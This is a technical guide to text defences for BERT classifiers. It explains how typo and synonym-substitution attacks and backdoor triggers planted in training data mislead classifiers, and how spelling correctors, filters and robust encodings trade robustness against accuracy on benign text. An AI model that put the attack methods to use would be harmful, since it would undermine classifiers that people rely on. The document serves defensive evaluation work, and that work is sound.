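# Text defences for BERT classifiers: accuracy cost and side effects on benign text

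## What a text defence does to a BERT classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. Many organisations build their classifiers on BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. An attacker can often get a text mislabelled by making small changes to it, such as adding a few typos or swapping in synonyms. A text defence is an extra step, inside the classifier or in front of it, meant to stop such changes from working.

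The defence also acts on benign text, meaning input that nobody has altered to mislead the model, including its natural typos and jargon. It may change a correct label, reject a valid message or delete an important word. When attacks are rare, almost all input is benign, so even a small rate of these errors can do more harm than the attacks would have done.

BERT is old for a language model but still widely used. It is an encoder, which means it turns text into numbers that other software can use and does not write text itself. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, report that BERT's standard version was downloaded 90 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one automated system can fetch the same model many times. Encoders are widely used to search documents, classify text and pick out names, and some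 screen the prompts that people send to chatbots for toxic content. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, found that such systems quite often still run on the original BERT.

Cost is the main reason to use BERT instead of a large language model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT and two of its relatives with two large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On short movie-review sentences, BERT and the better of the two large models both scored 94.4 out of 100. The estimated price per million requests was about $8 for BERT and $600 for the large model. On full-length reviews, the large models scored about three points higher. BERT's speed advantage is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. It was roughly two to nine times faster on the short sentences but slower than GPT-4o on the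 long reviews. An organisation can also run BERT on its own machines, which matters when the texts are confidential.

### From a sentence to a label

This section uses an example from *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020), which traces how BERT splits a sentence from a film review: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature".

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries, some of which are whole words and some fragments. WordPiece splits a sentence into these entries. It keeps a word whole if the word is in the vocabulary. Otherwise, it takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches what follows, and continues until nothing is left. Eleven of the twelve words in the example stay whole. "Communicates" is not in the vocabulary and becomes "communicate" plus "s", which makes thirteen pieces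 in total. The split does little harm because both pieces keep their usual meaning.

Each piece then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. The starting vector depends on the piece and its position. In each of twelve layers, BERT then recalculates every vector using all the others, to the left and to the right. The vector for "rather" therefore ends up different in "rather beautiful" than in "I would rather leave". BERT learned to use context this way by training as a masked language model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the pieces in about 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia, and trained the model to predict the hidden pieces from the words around them.

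The last step produces the label. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the final vector of that marker, $C$, stands for the text as a whole. A small extra layer, the classification head, holds one row of weights for each label. Multiplying $C$ by row $k$ gives a score $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

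The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. For its predictions to be useful, the developer first has to fine-tune the model by training the head and all of BERT's own weights on labelled examples of the task.

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Suppose the example sentence gets 2.0 for "positive" and −1.0 for "negative". The gap is 3.0, which gives "positive" a probability of about 95%. Another review might have a gap of only 0.2, which gives about 55%. Both are classified as "positive", but a much smaller change in the gap can flip the second review's label. The same change has the same effect whether it comes from an attacker, a typo or a defence that replaces a word.

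### What typos and rare words do to the pieces

Kumar and colleagues then replaced 5% of the characters in the sentence with neighbouring keys on the keyboard. Four words changed, and the thirteen pieces became seventeen:

| Original word | With a typo | Pieces after the typo |
|---|---|---|
| its | 8ts | 8 + ts |
| and | abd | abd |
| rather | rathee | rat + hee |
| nature | natuee | nat + ue + e |

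A person can easily read "natuee" as "nature", but BERT splits it into three fragments unrelated to nature and can recover the meaning only from the surrounding words. "Abd" is in BERT's vocabulary, so it stays whole and is treated as the wrong word.

Typos of this kind lower accuracy even without an attacker. With 5% of characters replaced, BERT's score in Kumar and colleagues' tests fell from 0.89 to 0.80 on short review sentences and from 0.93 to 0.79 on full reviews, even though the researchers had also put similar typos into the training texts. However, 5% is a high rate, with a typo in every third word of the example. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites a similar weakness in RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, which lost 33% of its accuracy on one classification task with artificial misspellings.

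The effect of a typo depends a good deal on which word it falls in. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one typo in a randomly chosen word lowered BERT's accuracy on movie-review sentences from 92.9 to 86.1. One typo in the word with the most influence on the result lowered it to 69.0, and one in the least influential word lowered it by barely a point. Accidental typos usually resemble the random case, while an attacker looks for the most influential word.

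WordPiece can also split correctly spelled words. In another review that Kumar and colleagues examine, it splits the surname in "ben bratt" into "brat" and "t", and the map service "mapquest" into "map" and "quest". It splits many clinical terms in the same way. BERT can learn what such a combination means during fine-tuning if the training examples contain it often enough. However, a defence based on detecting odd spellings or unexpected words can have difficulty distinguishing a rare name from a deliberate misspelling.

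Removing the splitting can itself make BERT perform worse. When Kumar and colleagues fed BERT only whole words, its score on a sentence-similarity task dropped from 0.89 to 0.69 even without added typos, because every word outside the vocabulary became the same "unknown" symbol. They did not retrain BERT for the new scheme, so we can infer little from this result about models that use a different scheme from the start.

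### How attackers mislead a classifier

An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong label while a reader still sees the same meaning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write this as two conditions on the altered text $x'$:

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon_{min}$$

Here $f(x')$ is the label that the classifier gives the altered text $x'$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close $x'$ is to the original text $x$, from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues set the minimum similarity at 0.84. A second language model calculates the similarity, so "the same meaning" in these experiments is an estimate, not a human reader's judgement.

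Some attacks swap, drop or replace letters until WordPiece splits an important word into useless fragments. Others find the words that matter most to the classifier and try synonyms for them until the label changes. The altered text can be free of spelling mistakes.

A backdoor attack begins before the classifier is in use. The attacker plants a trigger, which is a word or pattern, in the training data together with the label they want, and the model learns to connect the two. Afterwards, any text that contains the trigger tends to get that label. The model classifies other texts normally, so high clean accuracy (the share of benign test texts labelled correctly) does not reveal the backdoor.

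Without a defence, BERT lost most of its accuracy to adversarial examples in these tests. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, fine-tuned BERT on movie-review sentences and reached 91.5% accuracy on clean text. Accuracy fell to 6.6% under TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution program, and to 28.1% under another program, TextBugger. Li and colleagues set stricter limits, letting the attacker alter at most 30% of the words in a news item, but TextFooler still reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%.

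These figures are for an attacker with a great deal of access to the classifier. In the test on news items, TextFooler sent the classifier an average of 317 queries per text and needed only one altered version to succeed. An attacker who can send a message only once and never learns its label would probably do much less damage. Whether a defence is worth its drawbacks therefore depends partly on which kind of attacker the system is likely to face.

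### Where a defence can act

Li and colleagues divide defences by whether they come with a mathematical guarantee. For understanding the effect on benign text, it is more useful to divide them by where in the process they act, which gives four groups.

**Correcting characters.** A spelling corrector, or a table that turns look-alike symbols back into ordinary letters, cleans the text before WordPiece splits it. Both are preprocessing defences, which change the text before it reaches the classifier. A spelling corrector can replace a correct but unfamiliar word with a common one, such as "bratt" with "brat".

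Some defences **rewrite or randomise words** by paraphrasing the text, replacing words with synonyms or hiding some words. They often make several randomly altered copies and combine the classifier's labels for them by vote. These changes are meant to remove the exact wording the attack depends on, but they can also alter the word that determines a benign text's label, such as "beautiful" in the example.

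**Filtering texts or words.** A filter scores how suspicious each text or word is, then rejects texts or deletes words that score above a threshold. A common score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Legitimate text with rare terms or clumsy grammar can also exceed the threshold, in which case the filter deletes a word or rejects the whole message.

Some defences change how the classifier is trained. The developer adds adversarial examples to the training data, perturbs the word vectors during training, or discourages the model from becoming overconfident. These defences leave the incoming text unchanged, but they give the model different weights, so it can label some benign texts differently, sometimes more accurately.

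The evidence covers these four unevenly. Wang and Lin compare only defences that change the training. Li and colleagues also include several that randomise words. Neither benchmark covers spelling correctors, filters or backdoors, so their rankings cannot be used to choose between, for example, a spelling corrector and a new training method.

### Telling altered text from ordinary text

A defence receives only a string of characters, with no record of how it was produced. If an attacker and an honest writer both submit "natuee", any rule based on the text alone has to treat the two cases alike.

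Some changes to benign text are harmless, such as correcting "natuee" to "nature", which helps an honest writer as much as it hinders an attacker. But the same treatment is wrong for text that is unusual for a good reason, such as a surname, a product name or a technical abbreviation. Word substitutions raise the opposite problem. The attacker chooses real words close to the original meaning, so the form of the text may show hardly any sign of tampering.

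The conflict is easiest to see in a filter. If the suspicion scores of altered and benign texts overlap, no threshold fully separates them. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are benign texts or words that the filter treats as attacks.

The errors also affect some users more than others. Kumar and colleagues began their work because they were building a WhatsApp service that screens applicants for manual jobs. Many applicants had little formal education and typed on small phone keyboards, so their answers contained many misspellings. A filter that rejected badly spelled messages would turn away genuine applicants, mostly those who find writing hardest.

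## How to measure the cost on benign text

To measure how much a defence harms performance on benign text, evaluators run benign texts with known correct labels through the classifier twice, once with the defence off and once with it on, and compare the two results for each text. The texts should come from the system's real input, typos and jargon included, and should not include any used to train the classifier or adjust the defence.

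Suppose the set has 1,000 texts and the classifier labels 920 of them correctly without the defence. With the defence on, 30 of those answers become wrong, and 10 answers that were wrong become right.

| | Right with defence | Wrong with defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without defence | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Wrong without defence | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy on 1,000 texts falls from 92% to 90%. The defence changed the outcome for 40 texts, correcting 10 labels and making 30 wrong, but the accuracy figures show only the net loss of 20. The 10 corrections are a real benefit, but they don't help the people who wrote the 30 messages that are now mislabelled.

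Developers face the same problem when they replace a model with a newer version, and the research on such updates has useful measures for it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a correct answer that becomes wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of these, $b$, divided by the number of texts, $N$:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{b}{N} = \frac{30}{1000} = 3\%$$

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the negative flip impact, the share of the new system's errors that the change caused. Here it is 30 out of 100 errors, or 30%. This measure helps compare defences on classifiers with different error rates, because the negative flip rate cannot exceed the new system's error rate.

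Many correct answers can become wrong even when overall accuracy improves. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT with its larger version to recognise duplicate questions. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points, yet 2.82% of all answers went from right to wrong (negative flips). *MUSCLE* (2024) found a similar pattern in larger language models, with more negative flips where the update improved accuracy less.

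### Testing whether the difference is chance

Another 1,000 texts would give somewhat different counts. McNemar's test (1947) estimates whether chance alone could explain the difference between the number of correct answers lost with the defence and the number gained.

The test ignores the 960 texts whose outcome stayed the same. If the defence were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, the other 40 would split roughly evenly, like 40 tosses of a coin. The test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10. With $b$ answers lost and $c$ gained, the formula in *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which compares two classifiers in this way, gives:

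$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|30-10|-1)^2}{40} = \frac{361}{40} \approx 9.0$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability, or p-value, below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A value of 9.0 corresponds to about 0.3%, so chance is a poor explanation for this loss.

Now suppose a second defence breaks 12 answers and repairs 8, so that accuracy falls from 92.0% to 91.6%. The formula is an approximation that works less well for small counts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it from 25 changed outcomes upwards and calculates the exact coin-toss probability below that. For 12 against 8, the exact calculation is:

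$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{20}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.50$$

If the defence had no effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would still occur about half the time, so these results don't show that it lowers accuracy. They don't rule out a loss either, because an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.3 points. If 10,000 texts gave the same proportions, 120 against 80, the p-value would be about 0.6%, which would be clear evidence of a loss.

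Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. Treating 92% and 90% as results from two unrelated sets of 1,000 texts gives a p-value of about 12%, so the first defence would appear harmless. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites work in which Dietterich prefers McNemar's test to such a comparison of two proportions. McNemar's test assumes that the texts are independent, so fifty copies of the same form letter should count as one text.

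Defences that change the training need an extra check, because retraining BERT changes some answers even when nothing else is different. Fine-tuning starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. When Xie and colleagues changed only the seed on a task of recognising paraphrases, average accuracy stayed at 86.03%, but 4.17% of answers went from right to wrong. A 3% negative flip rate after adversarial training might have little to do with the defence. To find out, the developer can train several copies with the defence and several without, then check whether flips are more common between an undefended and a defended copy than between two undefended copies. A defence that alters words at random also needs repeated runs, since the same text may get a different label each time.

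### Breaking the results down

An average can hide a large loss in a small group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 texts in the first example contain a surname, a product name or a technical abbreviation. The counts might divide like this:

| Group | Texts | Right before | Broken | Repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rare terms | 100 | 90 | 18 | 2 | −16 points |
| Without rare terms | 900 | 830 | 12 | 8 | −0.4 points |

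The defence makes no demonstrable difference on most texts, but it turns one in five correct answers into errors on texts with rare terms. An organisation that mostly receives texts with rare terms would lose closer to 16 points of accuracy than two.

The tester can usefully group texts by topic, kind of author and vocabulary. Author groups could include people writing in a second language or people with little formal education, as in the job-screening service that Kumar and colleagues built. If information about authors is unavailable or too sensitive to collect, vocabulary is a practical substitute. The tester can sort texts by the share of words that WordPiece splits, or mark those containing names and codes.

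Within each group, the best measure is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. Xie and colleagues tested BERT and its larger replacement on 500 generated sentences for each language skill. On sentences with a synonym swapped in, BERT made no errors and the larger model got 42% wrong. On sentences about "more" and "less", the negative flip rate was zero, but only because BERT had already got every one wrong. These results came from one trained copy of each model, and results varied widely between copies.

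Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, one group on average will appear to suffer by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the limit by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) made three comparisons with McNemar's test, so it lowered the limit from 5% to about 1.67%. In the table above, the limit for two tests is 2.5%, and the p-value for the loss among texts with rare terms is far lower, at 0.04%. The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a group that looks bad by chance.

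### Measuring a filter

A filter can reject a text altogether, so the right-or-wrong table is not enough. For benign texts, the basic measure is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{benign texts rejected}}{\text{all benign texts examined}}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{altered texts rejected}}{\text{all texts rejected}}$$

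Neither measure includes the classifier's own mistakes on the texts that pass. What users experience is the share of benign texts that the filter accepts and the classifier then labels correctly:

$$\text{share served correctly} = \frac{\text{benign texts accepted and correctly labelled}}{\text{all benign texts}}$$

The share of benign texts that are both accepted and labelled correctly equals the accuracy on accepted benign texts multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy on accepted texts alone can mislead, because a filter can raise it by rejecting difficult texts. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 benign texts correctly, and a filter rejects 50 texts, 40 that the classifier would have labelled correctly and 10 that it would have got wrong. Of the 950 accepted texts, 880 are labelled correctly, so accuracy on accepted texts rises from 92% to 92.6%, while the share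 of all benign texts accepted and labelled correctly falls from 92% to 88%.

To include a filter in the paired comparison, the tester can count a lost answer each time the filter rejects a text that the classifier labelled correctly before the filter was added. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of count for systems that may decline to answer questions about images, and sets the threshold for declining to limit the loss. If a person reads the rejected messages and labels them correctly, the filter mainly adds work for that person and delays the messages, so the number of alarms matters more than the number of lost answers.

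For a filter that deletes single words, the false-positive rate is measured per word, and a low rate can still affect many texts. Li and colleagues tested on news items averaging 44 words and film reviews averaging 208. If a filter wrongly deleted 1% of words, independently of one another, it would remove at least one word from about 36% of 44-word texts and 88% of 208-word texts. Many of those deletions would do no harm, so the paired comparison of labels is still necessary.

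### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are altered. The filter catches 80% of the altered messages and has a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 100 altered messages it catches 80. Of the 9,900 benign messages it rejects 495. That makes 575 alarms, of which 80 are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{80}{80+495} \approx 14\%$$

The filter looks good on both of its rates, yet about six out of seven alarms are false. The reason is that there are 99 benign messages for every altered one. The share of altered messages in the input is called the base rate, and precision depends heavily on it:

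| Altered messages per 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and argues that people in the field are still unclear about how low a false-alarm rate has to be. In the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be right.

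*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector that reads computer commands as text and looks for malicious ones. When the developers checked it for false positives, they found far more than they had expected. They advise accepting many false alarms and having analysts sort through them, so as not to miss attacks. That advice does not suit a filter that rejects messages automatically, because no analyst reviews its decisions.

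A filter's overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The filter in the example classifies 9,485 of the 10,000 messages correctly, or 94.9%. A filter that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of them correctly. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which deals with altered images, therefore sets its threshold by the false-positive rate on legitimate examples instead of by accuracy.

The base rate of attacks is rarely known, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates and stating the rate assumed for each figure. It also recommends separate figures where base rates differ, for example by the action a message requests. A filter used only on requests to change bank details might face a much higher share of attacks than one used on all messages, so a larger share of its alarms would be correct.

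### What published results leave out

Many published tests of filters use about as many altered texts as benign ones. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023), for example, tests detectors for BERT on 1,500 of each. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it gives a much higher precision than the same detector would have in a system that is seldom attacked.

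*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2020) reports an F1 score of 91.4% for its filter on film reviews. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviews that were altered, with recall, the share of altered reviews that were flagged. The filter caught 92.0% of altered reviews and flagged 9.3% of unaltered ones. If only 1% of reviews were altered, the same rates would give a precision of about 9%. *Alert-ME* (2023) reports a lower false positive rate for one of its detectors, 0.6% to 5%, with 3.6% to 13.6% of attacks missed. If 1% of texts were altered, its precision would be about 62% if the best figures occurred together and 15% if the worst did.

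It also helps to check how a paper defines its metrics. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes its "true positive rate" in words that define precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks, although the term normally means the share of attacks caught. The paper compares detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, so the detector that performs best there may not be the best for an organisation that can tolerate only 1%.

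The choice of threshold can also make results look too favourable. For each dataset, Mozes and colleagues set the threshold so that their filter flagged at most 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set, a part of the data kept for such adjustments. On the test texts, the rate was 9.3% for one dataset and 11.4% for the other. These rates stayed close to 10% because the validation and test texts came from the same source. The rate could be quite different on an organisation's own messages. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, found that neural detectors with common default thresholds often flagged more than 10% of human-written text and never less than 1%. It concludes that users must calibrate such a detector on human text from their own field before using it.

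Calibration does not require examples of attacks. The organisation can aim for a 1% false-positive rate by scoring a few thousand of its own benign messages and choosing the threshold that 1% of them exceed. It should then check the rate on different messages. This check will be imprecise for a small group. Even if the filter rejects none of 100 messages from that group, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%.

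Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the label unchanged. Suppose a defence lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label from 95% to 55% on many texts. No label changes, so accuracy and the flip count stay the same. But if the organisation handles only predictions above 90% automatically and sends the rest to staff, staff will have much more work. The tester should therefore also record the probabilities and count how many texts cross any threshold the organisation uses. Some training defences lower confidence on purpose, so such thresholds may need resetting after the defence is installed.

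### How many texts are enough

The necessary number depends on how small a loss the test has to detect and on how many outcomes the defence changes. If $q$ is the share of texts whose outcome changes and $d$ is the loss in accuracy, a standard approximation for the number of texts is:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{d^2}$$

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level. If the defence changes 4% of outcomes, as in the first example, detecting a two-point loss requires about 800 texts, a one-point loss about 3,100 and a half-point loss about 12,600. Each subgroup that the tester wants to judge separately needs its own sample.

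Common public test sets are small by this standard. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest differences between the leading models of the time that such sets could reliably detect. Their estimates were 1.02 points for SST-2, which has 1,821 film-review sentences, and 1.62 points for MRPC, which has 1,725 sentence pairs. They also warn that a small test tends to exaggerate any significant difference it finds.

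Researchers often use only part of these sets. Wang and Lin criticise defence studies for often relying on small subsets, citing nine earlier papers, and argue for using the entire test set because a subset may give an incomplete picture. The main reason for sampling is that attacks are slow. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to attack 5,000 film reviews. Testing on benign text requires no attack, only one run with the defence and one without, so for most defences this reason does not apply. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. Sampling is easier to excuse when the defence itself is slow, as with methods that rewrite every text using a language model. One such method, ATInteR, was tested on sampled test sets.

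Wang and Lin are right about benign text, but a whole test set can still be small. One of theirs has only 1,066 film-review sentences. If a defence changes 4% of outcomes, the smallest loss that set can detect is about 1.7 points, and none of the eight defences they tested on it changed BERT's accuracy by much more than one point. A random sample is less precise than the full set it comes from, but it is not biased. An organisation choosing a defence will learn more from 3,000 randomly selected messages of its own than from a complete set of film reviews, because its messages contain the names, abbreviations and typos that the defence will have to process.

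## Spelling correction and character normalisation

Correcting typos before WordPiece splits the text can help honest writers, but it can also damage text that was already correct. Correctors sometimes replace unfamiliar words with common ones, and they may also give two valid words the same form, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

### Checking words against a dictionary

The simplest corrector leaves a word unchanged if it is in the dictionary. Otherwise, it searches for dictionary words one or two edits away, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces a letter. It then picks the candidate most frequent in ordinary text.

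Pyspellchecker, a free program, corrects spelling using edit distance and word frequency. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, ran it on a news sentence with several typos. It corrected "militqnts" to "militants", but changed "peast", a typo for "least", to "past" and left "abd", a typo for "and", as it was. It also changed "airstrikes", which was spelled correctly, to "airstrips", which is two edits away.

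Better checkers also use the surrounding words. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) used one called After the Deadline to correct film-review sentences before BERT classified them. Accuracy on clean text fell from 90.3% to 89.0%. The attacker tried every possible single typo inside words of at least four letters until the label changed. Under this attack, accuracy was 45.8% without the checker and 67.0% with it.

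On a second task, deciding whether two news sentences mean the same thing, reported clean accuracy rose from 89.0% with BERT alone to 89.9% with the checker, but this gain is doubtful. The paper gives a test set of 200 pairs, on which accuracy must be a multiple of 0.5%, so the checker was probably tested on a slightly different set from BERT alone.

### Recognising words from their letters and context

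Pruthi and colleagues' own defence is a small neural network that predicts the intended word at each position. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input. The network processes the sentence in both directions and either predicts a word from a 10,000-word vocabulary or marks it as unknown. The researchers trained it to recover the original text of film reviews from copies with artificial typos.

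Ignoring the order of the inner letters makes the network immune to swaps among them, but it also gives some valid words the same input, such as "trial" and "trail" or "marital" and "martial". Only context can then tell them apart. Such collisions would be far more common if the first and last letters were not fixed. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues found that two-thirds of the 466,551 entries in an English word list have exactly the same letters as at least one other entry.

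The larger problem is words outside the vocabulary. In the film reviews, 5.25% of the words in the test texts never appeared in the training texts. If they were spread evenly, about two-thirds of 20-word sentences would contain at least one. The system needs a rule for these words, called a back-off, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

- **Keep the word.** The corrector passes it to BERT unchanged. A rare name survives, but so does a typo in a rare word.
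- **Use a neutral word.** The corrector replaces it with "a", which says little about the label. This removes the typo, and also the name.
- **Ask a broader model.** A second network, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, makes its own guess. It knows more words but is less accurate overall, so the system uses it only when the first network fails.

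The table gives BERT's accuracy with each back-off, on clean text and when the attacker could make one or two typos.

| Back-off | Film reviews: clean | One typo | Two typos | News pairs: clean | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| Keep the word | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Broader model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
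| Neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word protects film reviews best because it leaves the attacker fewer options. When the corrector keeps unknown words, each new typo in such a word gives BERT a new string, and the attacker can keep trying until one works. Pruthi and colleagues measured this by altering one word in every permitted way and counting the different texts that reached the classifier. About 30% of the altered versions remained distinct when the corrector kept unknown words, 15% with the broader model and 11% with the neutral word. This is why the corrector with the broader model was not the most robust, even though it recognised the most words correctly.

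On benign text the order is reversed. Keeping unknown words lowers accuracy by half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance on a test set of this kind. Replacing them with a neutral word lowers it by two points on film reviews and five on news pairs. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the loss on news pairs to correctly spelled names that the corrector changed. This is plausible because the task compares sentences, and two reports about different companies can look like paraphrases once both names have become "a".

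A five-point drop on 200 pairs is a net loss of only ten answers. If the defence broke ten answers and repaired none, a result this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. If it broke 20 and repaired ten, the figure would be about 10%. The paper doesn't give these counts, so the size of the effect on names is uncertain.

The best back-off depends on how common attacks are. Backing off to a neutral word causes one more error per 100 benign film reviews than backing off to the broader model, but two fewer per 100 reviews under the one-typo attack. It therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than a third of reviews. On news pairs, keeping the word works better than replacing it with a neutral one, both on clean text and under the one-typo attack.

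### The same corrector on more tasks

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested Pruthi and colleagues' corrector on six tasks and found a much larger loss of accuracy. They also tested their own method, robust encodings, which is explained in the next part. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Task | BERT alone | With word corrector | With robust encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
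| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8 | 89.6 | 83.1 |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 87.7 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3 | 87.6 | 85.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 84.6 | 75.9 | 69.1 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 88.6 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Does a statement follow from a passage? (RTE) | 71.1 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| **Average, clean text** | 86.2 | 78.2 | 76.1 |
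| **Average, under attack** | 6.6 | 35.3 | 73.4 |

The corrector lowers average clean accuracy by eight points, and on RTE it leaves the classifier little better than guessing between the two labels. However, Jones and colleagues used only the neutral-word back-off, which gave the best protection in the original paper but also lowered clean accuracy the most. An organisation that keeps unknown words might lose far less accuracy, but nobody tested that option on these six tasks.

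The loss also depends on the task, at about four points for sentiment and for duplicate questions and seven to sixteen for the other four tasks. A film review usually contains several words that reveal its sentiment, so losing one often does no harm, but a single name or noun can determine whether one sentence follows from another.

The corrector restored accuracy to only 35.3% because the attacker could put a typo in every word, which made the attack stronger than in the original tests.

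### Giving similar words the same code

Jones and colleagues' method replaces each word with a code shared by similarly spelled words, rather than trying to guess the intended word. Most typos therefore leave the code unchanged.

The method starts with the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English and links any two that could become the same string through one typo each. For example, it links "at" and "aunt" because both can become "aut". It then groups linked words and replaces each word with a code, which is the most frequent word in its group. A string outside the list, such as a typo, gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. If it could not have come from any listed word, the method replaces it with the symbol BERT uses for a hidden word. The developer then fine-tunes BERT on the encoded text.

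Putting all linked words in one group gives the strongest protection, but long chains of links then merge words that share no typo, such as "at" and "about". Jones and colleagues' better version weighs protection against the distinctions that each merger destroys. Their formula for the second part simplifies when a group has only two words. If the words have frequencies $p$ and $q$, the cost of merging them is:

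$$\text{cost} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If two words occur 5,000 and 2,000 times per million words, the penalty for merging them is about 2,860. If the second word occurs only once per million, the penalty is about 2. The method therefore readily merges rare words into common ones. This is sensible for average accuracy because few texts contain any particular rare word, but a text that does contain one may lose its most informative word. Jones and colleagues expect this effect, noting that a classifier will treat the shared code much like the common word.

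Unlike a corrector, robust encodings can guarantee for some texts that the classifier is right on every permitted variant. The four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has about 432 million permitted variants, too many to test one by one. Robust encodings reduce these to a small number of codes, and a program can check them all. For 66% of the SST-2 sentences, every permitted variant produces the same code. On average over the six tasks, the classifier was right on every permitted variant of 71.3% of the texts. The 73.4% in the table comes from a limited search, which misses some successful attacks.

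The defence lowers clean accuracy by ten points on average and by more than fifteen on MNLI. Most of this loss comes from covering many kinds of typo. In another test, Jones and colleagues defended only against rearranged inner letters, so words shared a code only if they had the same first letter, last letter and inner letters. Average clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points, to 81.4%, and stayed there under every possible rearrangement. On film reviews the loss was only 0.6 points. But this version gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds or deletes a letter.

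### Restoring whole sentences with BERT

BERT-Defense, Keller and colleagues' method, uses BERT's masked language model to correct typos. For each string in the sentence, it first gives every entry in BERT's vocabulary a probability, which is higher for entries fewer edits away. It then hides one position at a time, uses BERT to predict the missing piece from the context, and multiplies BERT's probabilities by the edit-based ones. It goes over the sentence twice this way, so that better guesses for some words improve the context for others. Where a string could be split in several ways, a second language model, GPT, helps choose the most fluent result.

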